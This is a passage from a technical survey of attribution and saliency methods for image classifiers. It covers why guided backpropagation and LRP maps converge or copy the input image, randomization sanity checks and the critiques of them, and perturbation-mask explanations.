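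The other two rules fail in this small network because the weighted filters they add up average to zero. The gradient uses only the active filters but multiplies them by both positive and negative weights. DeConvNet keeps only the positive weights but adds up all the filters. Nie and colleagues prove that both rules produce approximately random noise.

Max pooling keeps DeConvNet pictures of real photographs from being noise. The largest value in a pooling window is usually positive, so the switches send the signal mostly to positions where the filter was active. The switches therefore approximate the missing ReLU mask. Because the approximation is imperfect, DeConvNet can never recover the image exactly, which might explain the odd textures in its pictures.

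Small filters matter because the number of filters needed for a given error ε grows roughly as p/ε², where p is the number of values each filter covers. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours covers 27 values, and on the order of a thousand such filters bring the error below 0.1. A neuron connected to the whole photograph covers about 150,000 values, so many more such neurons would be needed for the same error.

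Nie and colleagues tested these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognizable cat. Adding max pooling made the DeConvNet picture recognizable too. When they replaced the convolutional layer with 4,096 neurons that each took the whole photograph as input, every method produced noise. Even with the photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, 70,000 such neurons did worse than 64 convolutional filters.

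### What training changes

A trained network violates the theorem's assumptions because its filters no longer point in all directions. First-layer filters mostly detect edges, so a patch without an edge activates few of them and disappears from the map. Later layers remove more patches. The resulting map shows the photograph without the parts the network filtered out, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery.

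To explain why the class has so little effect, they compare the incoming weights of two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, the first layer after the convolutions, and find that the histograms are very similar. They infer that the backward pass gives nearly the same picture F(x) from any neuron in the layer. Guided backpropagation then combines these pictures using non-negative weights, so every class gets F(x) after rescaling.

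The inference from the histograms is weak because two sets of weights, such as (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), can have identical histograms but connect to different inputs. The conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it comes from the maps.

In one experiment, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a panda as a busby (a fur hat) after an alteration that a person would hardly notice. The guided backpropagation and DeConvNet maps stayed almost the same, which fits the idea that these methods recover the image, since the image had barely changed. The gradient map changed greatly, but this is harder to interpret because gradient maps are noisy and might change just as much after a random alteration that did not affect the predicted class.

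Another experiment kept the trained weights up to a chosen layer of VGG-16 and randomized all later weights. The more convolutional layers kept their trained weights, the more background disappeared from the guided backpropagation map. The layers after the last convolutional block combine visual patterns into class scores, and whether their weights were trained or random made almost no difference to the map.

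Zheng and colleagues show that random weights need not be normally distributed for a map to recover the image, as long as all directions are equally likely. They tested this on random VGG-16 networks, measuring resemblance by the cosine of the angle between map and image. With weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, the maps resembled the image about as closely as with normally distributed weights. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, the resemblance was significantly weaker. Their theory also extends image recovery to methods that pass on only positive contributions, including excitation backpropagation. As Nie's account would suggest, the maps resembled the image less in the trained network than in the random one.

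Zheng and colleagues propose reading the maps as the information from the image that reaches the decision, rather than as scores of importance. To test this, they converted guided backpropagation maps back into images and fed them to a network trained on small photographs. When the network responded to the map much as it had to the original image, its prediction for the original was more likely to be correct. This makes the maps useful for studying what information a network retains, although a map of that information can still be the same for every class.

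### Repeated multiplication forgets where it started

Excitation backpropagation has no ReLU in its backward pass, and Sixt and colleagues explain its behaviour differently. At each layer it multiplies the signal by a matrix whose entries are the shares of positive contributions, so none of them is negative. For a network of n layers, the map is

M = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₙ v

where v selects the class. The last layer acts on v first, and every earlier layer then mixes the result further.

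A two-by-two matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) is enough to show the effect. We start with the vector (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for another, and repeatedly multiply both by the matrix.

| Multiplications | Starting from (1, 0) | Starting from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| 2 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) | 0.9989 |
| 3 | (13, 8) | (8, 5) | 0.99998 |

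The two signals start at right angles, and after three steps they point in almost the same direction. They still differ in size, but rescaling the maps for display removes that difference.

By the theorem, a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, cγᵀ. Multiplying this matrix by any vector v gives (γ · v)c, a multiple of the fixed pattern c. Each product is a mixture of the columns of the matrices before it, so it lies in the cone between those columns, and this cone narrows at every step. The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles, because columns at right angles can keep parts of the signal separate.

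Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In simulations with non-negative matrices of VGG-16's dimensions, the signals converged exponentially fast and were identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications.

Convolution slows this down. A one-pixel filter doesn't mix positions, so the signal converges separately at each position and the class can still change how bright each region is. Larger filters mix neighbouring positions. In ResNet-50, whose last convolutional grid is only 7 by 7, a few 3 by 3 filters connect almost all positions.

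### Why negative values help

Negative entries can prevent the collapse. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) rotates every vector by 45 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of √2. It sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 1). These two vectors are still at right angles, and they remain so after any number of further multiplications by the matrix.

But negative entries don't guarantee that the maps will look different. If the matrix has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), the same two starting vectors become (2, −1) and (−1, 1), whose cosine similarity is −0.949. Further steps bring them closer to pointing in opposite directions, so the maps end up as negatives of each other and look the same once the signs are discarded.

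On real networks, Sixt and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of signals that had started from random vectors. All the methods they tested reached at least 0.99, with three exceptions:

- LRP in its basic form, which is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks;
- DeepLIFT;
- a variant of LRP with heavily weighted negative contributions, which converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and whose maps were noisy.

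Even in a network of six layers, the positive-only form of LRP had a median similarity above 0.999999.

One comparison of maps for different classes used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Maps from the converging methods scored very close to 1, and maps from the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For VGG-16, the positive-only LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

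The theorem covers excitation backpropagation, positive-only LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, a related method that uses the same positive-only rule after every ReLU. The evidence that PatternAttribution and the LRP variants with some negative contributions also converge comes mainly from measurements. The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation or DeConvNet, because they apply a ReLU in the backward pass, which makes that pass nonlinear. Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie's analysis for these two methods.

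DeepLIFT provides the best evidence that losing the negative values causes the collapse. When Sixt and colleagues cut the connection between its positive and negative signals and changed nothing else, it converged too.

Zheng and colleagues object that the theory predicts too much insensitivity. They set nearly all the weights in the top layers to zero, for example keeping 0.25 per cent of the inputs to a fully connected layer, and the maps changed markedly. This result does not clearly contradict the theory, because a matrix made up mostly of zeros can easily have zero columns or columns at right angles, which the theorem excludes. Such a matrix also leaves the signal only a few routes to the image, and could change the brightness of whole regions even if the detail within them stayed fixed.

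### A term that the probabilities cancel

The true gradient neither recovers the image nor converges in this way, yet Mahendran and Vedaldi found little difference between its maps for different neurons. A shared part of the class scores could produce such a result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every class score. The factor exp g(x) cancels in the softmax, so no probability changes for any image. The gradient of each class score, however, becomes

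∇S(k) + ∇g

Suppose two classes have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, and ∇g is (10, 10). Adding ∇g to each gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine similarity of 0.995. The classifier makes exactly the same predictions as before, but its two maps now look alike.

The difference between the two gradients is still (1, −1). This holds for every g, because

S(a) − S(b) = log( P(a)/P(b) )

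The right-hand side contains only probabilities, so a map of the difference between two class scores explains something that the classifier's predictions determine. A map of one score also contains a part that the predictions do not determine. However, the difference map addresses only the narrower question of why class a rather than class b.

Wang and Wang had made a similar point about linear classifiers, but g can be any function. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a trained VGG19, altered so that heatmaps of the class scores mark the upper left corner for every class, while heatmaps of the probabilities stay the same. The problem also affects methods that don't use gradients. If one measures occlusion by the class score, the result changes by g(image) − g(covered image) for every class.

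Srinivas and Fleuret prove that a large common term is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one. The usual training error depends only on the probabilities, so it does not constrain g directly, although the starting weights and any penalty on large weights may. Nie found that the gradient maps for different classes of the same photograph differed greatly, which suggests that the common term does not dominate in VGG-16. One could measure the common term by averaging the gradient maps over all classes and comparing that average with the differences between the maps.

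If class scores can have almost any gradient, it is surprising that gradient maps look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. In an experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, networks trained to strengthen this implicit model gave clearer gradient maps. These maps were also better than an ordinary network's own gradients at identifying which pixels that network could do without. A map can thus do well partly because it reflects what the images are like, without being specific to the network it is supposed to explain.

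Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores. Explaining the probability instead avoids the term common to all the scores, but when the network is almost certain, the probability's gradient is close to zero, so small disturbances can dominate the map. They also show that adding a tiny, rapidly varying wave to the training error barely changes its value but changes its gradient a lot. The difference between two class scores avoids the near-zero gradient, but it is still affected by such waves if each score contains a different one.

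*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that researchers often do not distinguish clearly between scores and probabilities. In its tests, gradient-based methods and methods like integrated gradients located the relevant region better with class scores, while methods like Grad-CAM did better with probabilities. A map that locates the region well can still contain a term common to the maps for different outputs, because that term may well lie on the main object.

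### Which explanation fits which method

The three mechanisms can occur together, but each has a clear main domain.

| Method | Image recovery | Convergence | Common term in the class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | No | No | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Proved for random weights | Measured, but outside the theorem | Depends on how the network computes it |
| DeConvNet | Approximate, with max pooling | Measured, but outside the theorem | Depends on how the network computes it |
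| Excitation backpropagation, positive-only LRP | Proved for random weights | Proved under the theorem's conditions | Depends on how the network computes it |
| DeepLIFT | Not shown | Not observed | Yes |

Subtracting one class map from another removes a common term exactly, but it does much less for a method that has converged. In the example with three multiplications, (13, 8) − (8, 5) = (5, 3), which points in nearly the same direction as the original maps. Rescaling each map to add up to 1 before subtracting restores the contrast between the classes, but the difference is only about (0.004, −0.004). That is less than 1 per cent of the size of the maps, and it shrinks about sevenfold with each further multiplication. Contrastive excitation backpropagation subtracts near the output, but the rest of the pass is linear, so (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1) also becomes (5, 3) after three multiplications.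 Sixt and colleagues accept that the method makes maps more sensitive to the class, but they conclude that the maps still converge and that more fully connected layers would make them insensitive again.

### The reply from the authors of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, who include several of LRP's inventors, argue that some similarity between maps is correct. They are answering critics who expected a map to change completely after one randomizes a network's later layers, but the argument also applies to classes. Write the class score as

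S(k) = gₖ(φ(x))

where φ stands for the early layers, which all classes share. If changing a pixel has no effect on φ(x), it cannot affect any class score, and every faithful map should give that pixel a value of zero. Maps for different classes should therefore have many of their dark regions in common.

This is a good reason not to demand completely different maps, but it explains only the dark regions. Two classes can use the same early features in different proportions, and a faithful map should then show different values in the bright regions. Binder and colleagues also point out that noise lowers SSIM, which may account for part of the gap between gradient maps and LRP maps. That objection does not apply to the DeepLIFT result, where cutting one connection was enough to make the maps converge.

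Their other evidence comes from occluding regions of the image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP predicted the resulting change in the network's output much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients did. This is evidence that the maps mark pixels the network needs, but a map that outlined the main object for every class could achieve the same result, because hiding that object usually lowers the probability of the leading class.

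LRP users also rarely apply the positive-only rule in every layer. They often combine basic LRP in the fully connected layers, where it preserves signs, with a rule that favours positive contributions in the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues tested two such combinations. In VGG-16, the class could still change the brightness of whole regions but not the fine detail within them. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the signals converged across the whole image. The coarse location in a combined map may therefore depend on the class even when the fine detail does not.

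### Rules for transformers

Transformers need additional rules because they multiply activations by attention weights that also depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats these weights as constants during the backward pass. If pᵢⱼ is the attention weight from item i to item j, relevance flows back as

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ ( xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ ) R(yⱼ)

This amounts to gradient times input with the attention weights, and the scaling factors in the normalization layers, held fixed.

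AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also traces relevance through the attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that AttnLRP divides relevance between the weights and the values they multiply, and adds a rule for the softmax that produces the weights. Relevance passes through ordinary activation functions unchanged, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Early implementations had left out the layers between the attention blocks. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP's rules to score the parts of a multimodal model's input.

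The convergence theorem does not cover these rules, because the activations in a transformer can be negative, and so can the shares xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes an efficient version of AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which is closer to basic LRP than to the positive-only rule. This makes a collapse less likely, but signed matrices can converge too, as the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) does. Repeating Sixt's measurement with random starting vectors would show whether a collapse occurs in a given model.

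Keeping total relevance the same from layer to layer does not guarantee that maps for different outputs will differ. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) names this conservation and numerical stability as two principles behind the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Excitation backpropagation also conserves its total, yet its maps for different outputs converge.

The common term can also occur in language models, since they apply softmax to scores, one for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Adding g(x) to all the scores doesn't change any token's probability, but it can change the relevance map for each token. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote "Paris" and not "London" can cancel the common term by starting the backward pass from the difference between the two scores.

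## Whether the map depends on what the network has learned

Nie and colleagues found that the last layers of VGG-16 hardly affect a guided backpropagation map, whether their weights are trained or random. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this kind of comparison into a general test for attribution methods. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change when random numbers replace the weights. A second test randomizes the training labels instead.

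### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test replaces trained weights with random ones layer by layer, from the class scores down, until no trained weights are left. After each layer, it computes the map for the same image again and compares it with the original map. In a variant, only one layer at a time has random weights and the others stay trained.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it correctly predicted more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. A network can do this only by memorizing the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. They then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

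They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps. They ran both tests on a small convolutional network and a small fully connected one, trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They measured similarity in four ways:

- rank correlation with the signs of the scores;
- rank correlation of the absolute values;
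- SSIM;
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarize the directions of the edges in each part of a map.

As a calibration, they compared maps with random noise and noise with noise. The average never rose above 0.08 on any measure.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
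| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change almost at once, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the digit stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Map stays almost the same | Map changes somewhat, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test. In a medical example, Adebayo and colleagues randomized all the weights of a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. The guided backpropagation maps before and after were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used them to check what the network had learned about bones.

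Gradient times input gave a mixed result because it multiplies the gradient by the image. For an image with the pixel values (0, 0, 3, 1), the random gradients (0.5, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 2, −1, 1) give the maps (0, 0, 3, −1) and (0, 0, −3, 1). These maps are opposites, but their absolute values are both (0, 0, 3, 1), a copy of the image. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly replied to the original result that integrated gradients passes the weight test if the signs are kept. The figures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* agree with this, since the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. However, software that shows only absolute values discards the signs, which are the part of the map that responded to training.

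### An edge detector as a control

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. On three photographs, Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like the maps from some attribution methods. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants resembled that output most and also changed least under randomization. These methods still gave similar maps when everything in a photograph except its edges was set to zero.

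Leavitt and Morcos point out that many studies of attribution maps lacked a baseline showing what a procedure with no access to the network would have drawn. Without that baseline, a convincing map is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

Resemblance to an edge picture does not by itself condemn a map, because a network may well rely on edges. Nor is it confined to methods that fail the tests. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. In one dimension, with the arbitrary filter (2, 1, −2), the output is

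S = Σᵢ relu(2xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − 2xᵢ₊₁)

Suppose the image is a long row of pixels with value 1 up to some point and 5 after it. In the uniform stretches every unit is active, and the gradient is 1 at every pixel. Two units next to the step are inactive, which changes the gradient at the four nearest pixels to −1, −2, 2 and 3. The plain gradient therefore marks the edge even though the network has not been trained. The gradient still depends on the weights, because another filter would give other values near the edge, but a viewer who sees only a bright line would not notice the difference.

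### What a pass and a failure establish

Let M(x, θ) be the map for image x and trained weights θ, and let θ′ be random weights. A method fails on this image if

M(x, θ) ≈ M(x, θ′)

If a map looks the same whether or not the network has been trained, it is no evidence of what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of training a network on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps match those of a network trained on the real diagnoses, the maps do not explain the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

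Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. Random dots, redrawn for each network, would pass both tests, and they would also score well for class sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

Failing the test shows only that a method produces similar maps for two particular networks on particular images. We can conclude that the method ignores the weights in general only if we assume that correct maps for the two networks would have looked different.

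### When both networks deserve the same map

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute that assumption. An MNIST image contains only the strokes of a digit. A trained network relies on those strokes, and a random network may respond to them too, so a correct map could mark the digit for both networks. ImageNet photographs may cause the same problem, since most show one centred object.

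Yona and Greenfeld restate the question as one about causes. The choice of task affects both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses, so it can hide the effect of training on the map. To remove this confounding, they average over tasks t:

Λ(x) = Σₜ [ M(x, θₜ) − M(x, θ′) ] · P(t | x)

Here θₜ are the weights after training on task t, and P(t | x) is the probability that image x belongs to that task. The original experiments correspond to using only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld add artificial ones in which a trained network must ignore part of what a random network responds to:

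- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognize whether a digit was whole.
- They drew a rectangle or a circle on some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. A ResNet-18 reached an accuracy of about 77 per cent.

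In the examples, guided backpropagation and the gradient both gave different maps for a trained network than for a random one. On the picture of an espresso and a baboon, both methods marked only the espresso when the network had been trained on the task. They marked both halves of the picture for a random network and for an ImageNet network without the extra training.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores over many images, but a few clear examples are enough to disprove a universal claim. They are less useful for explaining an ordinary photograph classifier, because an artificial task can make Λ(x) large even if the map barely responds to training on the natural task.

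Nie's account of guided backpropagation suggests how both results can be true. Trained early layers filter out parts of the image, and the method reconstructs what is left. This could remove the baboon from the map even if the method cannot distinguish one class score from another. Randomizing only the last layer of the espresso network would test this explanation. If the map still marked only the espresso, it would depend on the learned filters but not on how the network uses them to choose a class.

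Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method should depend on the model. But they conclude that this requirement, when properly tested, may be too weak to separate the existing methods, since both methods they tested met it.

### What survives randomization from the top

Binder and colleagues object to the order of randomization. While the early layers keep their trained weights, they go on producing the same activations, so faithful maps should keep many of their dark regions, as they should when only the class changes. A further theorem concerns the bright regions. Suppose that in the last trained layer one group of activations is strong and another weak, with every strong activation at least K times as large as any weak one. A neuron in the layer above adds them up with random, normally distributed weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the probability that the weak group contributes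 more is at most

½ − (1/π) · arctan( K / √(n_weak / n_strong) )

where n_weak and n_strong are the numbers of activations in the two groups. For K = 10 and groups of equal size, this is about 3 per cent. Even if the weak group is 25 times larger, it is only about 15 per cent. Regions that strongly excite the trained layers therefore tend to dominate the output under almost any random weights, and faithful maps before and after should share many bright regions.

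Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. In ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer and compared the 1,000 class scores before and after. The scores remained clearly correlated because most of the signal had bypassed the random layer. A network that still gives similar scores should get a similar map. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) also argues that an explanation can't be faulted for staying the same if the randomized model can still make meaningful predictions.

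These arguments are strong against the early steps of the test but weak against the last, when every layer is random and no trained activations remain. Guided backpropagation maps in the original experiments stayed almost the same even at that step, as expected from the theorem that the method reproduces the input image in a random network.

Binder and colleagues also object that nobody would deploy a randomized network. That makes the size of the change in the map hard to interpret, but a control, like a placebo in a drug trial, does not have to be something anyone would use in practice.

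### Noise, and two repaired tests

The other main criticism concerns how one measures similarity. For a patch of two maps A and B, SSIM is

[ (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) ] · [ (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂) ]

where μ stands for a mean, σ² for a variance and σ_AB for the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero. The test then gives its best score to a map without any information. Gradient maps of ReLU networks resemble noise, so they can pass for this reason alone. Other similarity measures have the same weakness. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers may use the test to decide whether randomization has an effect on a map, but not to rank the methods that pass.

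In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) try to repair the test in two ways. Hedström (2023) first proposed both in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Weber and Lapuschkin co-wrote both the 2024 paper and Binder's.

Their smooth version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, and randomizes the network's layers from the input upwards. On ImageNet photographs, this raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods considerably and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise had made gradient-based maps look more sensitive to randomization, but the noise that averaging removes accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

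Their efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins, calculates the share pᵢ of pixels in each bin, and measures how evenly the pixels are spread by the entropy

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The result of the test is the relative increase after one randomizes the whole network:

( H(random) − H(trained) ) / H(trained)

If a trained network's map has three quarters of its pixels in one bin and a quarter in another, its entropy is 0.56. If the random network's map spreads them evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the result, the relative increase, is about 1.5. Hedström and colleagues expect a large increase from a faithful method because a random network's output is less informative.

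They applied the efficient version to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method was best in every setting. Random dots generally ranked lower than in the original test, but in some settings they still narrowly beat basic LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

The new ranking of guided backpropagation is weak evidence that its maps depend on training. Entropy doesn't depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling a map's pixels leaves its entropy unchanged. A method could score zero even if its bright region moved from the dog to the grass, and could score well while still marking the dog if its values spread out. Unlike the original test, the efficient version doesn't measure whether the map marks the same places.

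Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistent each version's results are under slight disturbances to the images or weights, and whether the results change under severe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 in 16 comparisons and never scored highest. The efficient version scored highest in nine and the smooth version in seven, but neither exceeded 0.74, and many differences were within the margin of error.

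### What is left of the original result

Adebayo and colleagues wrote that some widely used methods are independent of both the model and its training data. The espresso example shows that this is not always true of guided backpropagation. Hedström and colleagues also found that every method they tried changed to some degree after randomization, although even a very small change would count.

There is good evidence for the narrower claim that guided backpropagation maps hardly depend on the later layers for photographs with one main object. Noise cannot explain this, because averaging it away barely changed the method's scores. The preserved activations cannot fully explain it either, because the maps also stayed similar when every layer was random.

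The replies do weaken the case for recommending a method because it passed the test. The gradient passed partly because its maps are noisy, and it did worse than guided backpropagation when Binder and colleagues hid the pixels each method had marked. None of the critics disputes the finding that an analyst cannot tell whether a network was trained just by looking at a map that neatly outlines a bird.

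### Uses and revisions since 2025

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the weight test as a measure of fidelity and notes that it can apply to any type of explanation for which one can define similarity. Recent papers still differ on which layers to randomize and how to compare the maps.

*FedXCrop* (2026) trained a network to recognize crop diseases from photographs and used 40 images of apple leaves for the test. The numbers are rank correlations with the original map.

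| Weights randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Four more blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because low-level image structure determines much of its map. That may be true, but the high values occur while most of the network is still trained, which is where Binder's argument applies. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized only the last three layers of VGG-16, so its result is ambiguous in the same way. However, it cites the criticism and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

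The results of randomizing a single layer can be even harder to interpret. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains the distance between two embeddings. Randomizing the layers one after another, starting from either end, gave rank correlations between −0.24 and 0.30 at every step, but shuffling the weights of the fourth layer alone left the correlation at 0.92. Whether that high correlation is a fault depends on how much the fourth layer matters to the output, so it would help to report how much the output changed as well as the map.

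The choice of similarity measure can also change whether a map passes the test. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of transformers for medical images, the model's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomization, which looks like a clear failure. Yet the rank correlation between the two maps' patch values was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values easily produce this combination. For example, the maps (1, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5.

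*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder's criticism and reports rank correlation and HOG similarity after full randomization. Full randomization answers the objection about trained activations, but the objection about noise still applies without SSIM, because independent noise lowers rank correlation too.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to weather models, also measures how closely the maps of the trained and random networks each resemble the input. This comparison can detect a map that is mostly a copy of the input. The paper repeats the test with five sets of random weights and finds stable results across different forecasts.

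*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such repetitions into a formal hypothesis test. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The test would run the same analysis on many random networks and check whether the trained network's result stands out. With R random networks, the smallest p-value a simple rank-based test can give is 1/(R + 1). Five random networks therefore can't give a p-value below about 0.17, and reaching the usual threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19.

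Methods other than attribution maps also need such controls. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activations into features that people can try to label. In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones on automatic measures of interpretability.

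*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar and suggests stricter comparisons, such as networks with only one block randomized or checkpoints saved partway through training. For an attribution map, a partly trained network that recognizes dogs but confuses the breeds would be a stricter control than one that recognizes nothing.

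## Maps defined by the effect of a perturbation

Perturbation methods start from a stated property, such as "blurring this region stops the network from recognizing the dog", and search for the region that has it. The resulting map therefore has a definite meaning in terms of what the network would do, which a map can lack even if it changes with the class and the network's weights. Occlusion is a simple version that tests one square at a time. The methods below search over regions of any shape.

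### An explanation as a prediction

Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts how a model responds to certain inputs. For a classifier that outputs +1 when it detects a robin, one rule is that the output is +1 exactly when the picture shows a robin. Another is that rotating a picture leaves the output unchanged. Since a rule makes predictions, one can measure its faithfulness by how often it is wrong:

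error(Q) = probability that rule Q fails on a randomly drawn input

A lower error means a more faithful explanation. The error depends on which inputs one samples, so a rule may be accurate for photographs and wrong for cartoons.

A rule can have low error and still be useless, as with "rotating a picture by 0 degrees changes nothing", which is always right. Fong and Vedaldi therefore look for the rule that implies the most. For example, a 30-degree rule implies more than a 10-degree rule, because if the output stays the same under every rotation of up to 30 degrees, it also stays the same under every rotation of up to 10.

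The relevant inputs for an attribution map are copies of one photograph with different parts deleted. The map is then a prediction of how the network's output changes when someone deletes the parts it marks.

### Deletion and preservation

A mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. Let m ⊗ x be the photograph x after applying the mask, and f the network's output for the class. Fong and Vedaldi propose two searches:

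deletion: minimize f(m ⊗ x) + λ Σᵤ (1 − m(u))

preservation: minimize −f(m ⊗ x) + λ Σᵤ m(u)

The constant λ is the penalty per pixel. Deletion looks for the smallest region whose removal stops the network from recognizing the object, and preservation looks for the smallest region that alone is enough for the network to recognize it. In both cases the program computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the mask, adjusts the mask slightly and repeats, usually 300 times. The gradient only guides this search, and anyone can check the finished mask by applying it to the photograph and running the network.

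The same check works on other methods' maps. On a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backpropagation marked the rear bumper, but blurring a box there raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. Blurring a box chosen from the deletion mask lowered the probability sharply. On a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask marked a spoon more than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars.

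They also used the masks to test whether the network relies more on animals' faces than on their feet. In 3,558 photographs with marked eyes and feet, the masks deleted the eyes more than the feet on average in all 76 animal classes. Part of this difference may come from the search for the mask, because it starts from a circle in the centre of the picture and feet tend to be near the bottom.

### Masks that exploit the network

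If the mask can take any shape, the search often finds one that changes the network's output without deleting the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup, and the network no longer recognized the cup. In another, it added sharp artefacts to the sky instead of deleting the pole. Tiny, carefully chosen alterations to an image are known to change a network's output, and an unrestricted mask can produce them.

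These masks do satisfy the stated property, since applying them really does lower the output. Fong and Vedaldi accept that they reveal something about the network, but want to describe its behaviour on images it might normally receive. They therefore restrict the search in three ways:

- They learn a coarse mask, 28 by 28 values for GoogLeNet, then enlarge and blur it.
- They add a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values.
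- They shift the mask by a few pixels at random during the search, so that it cannot depend on exact alignment.

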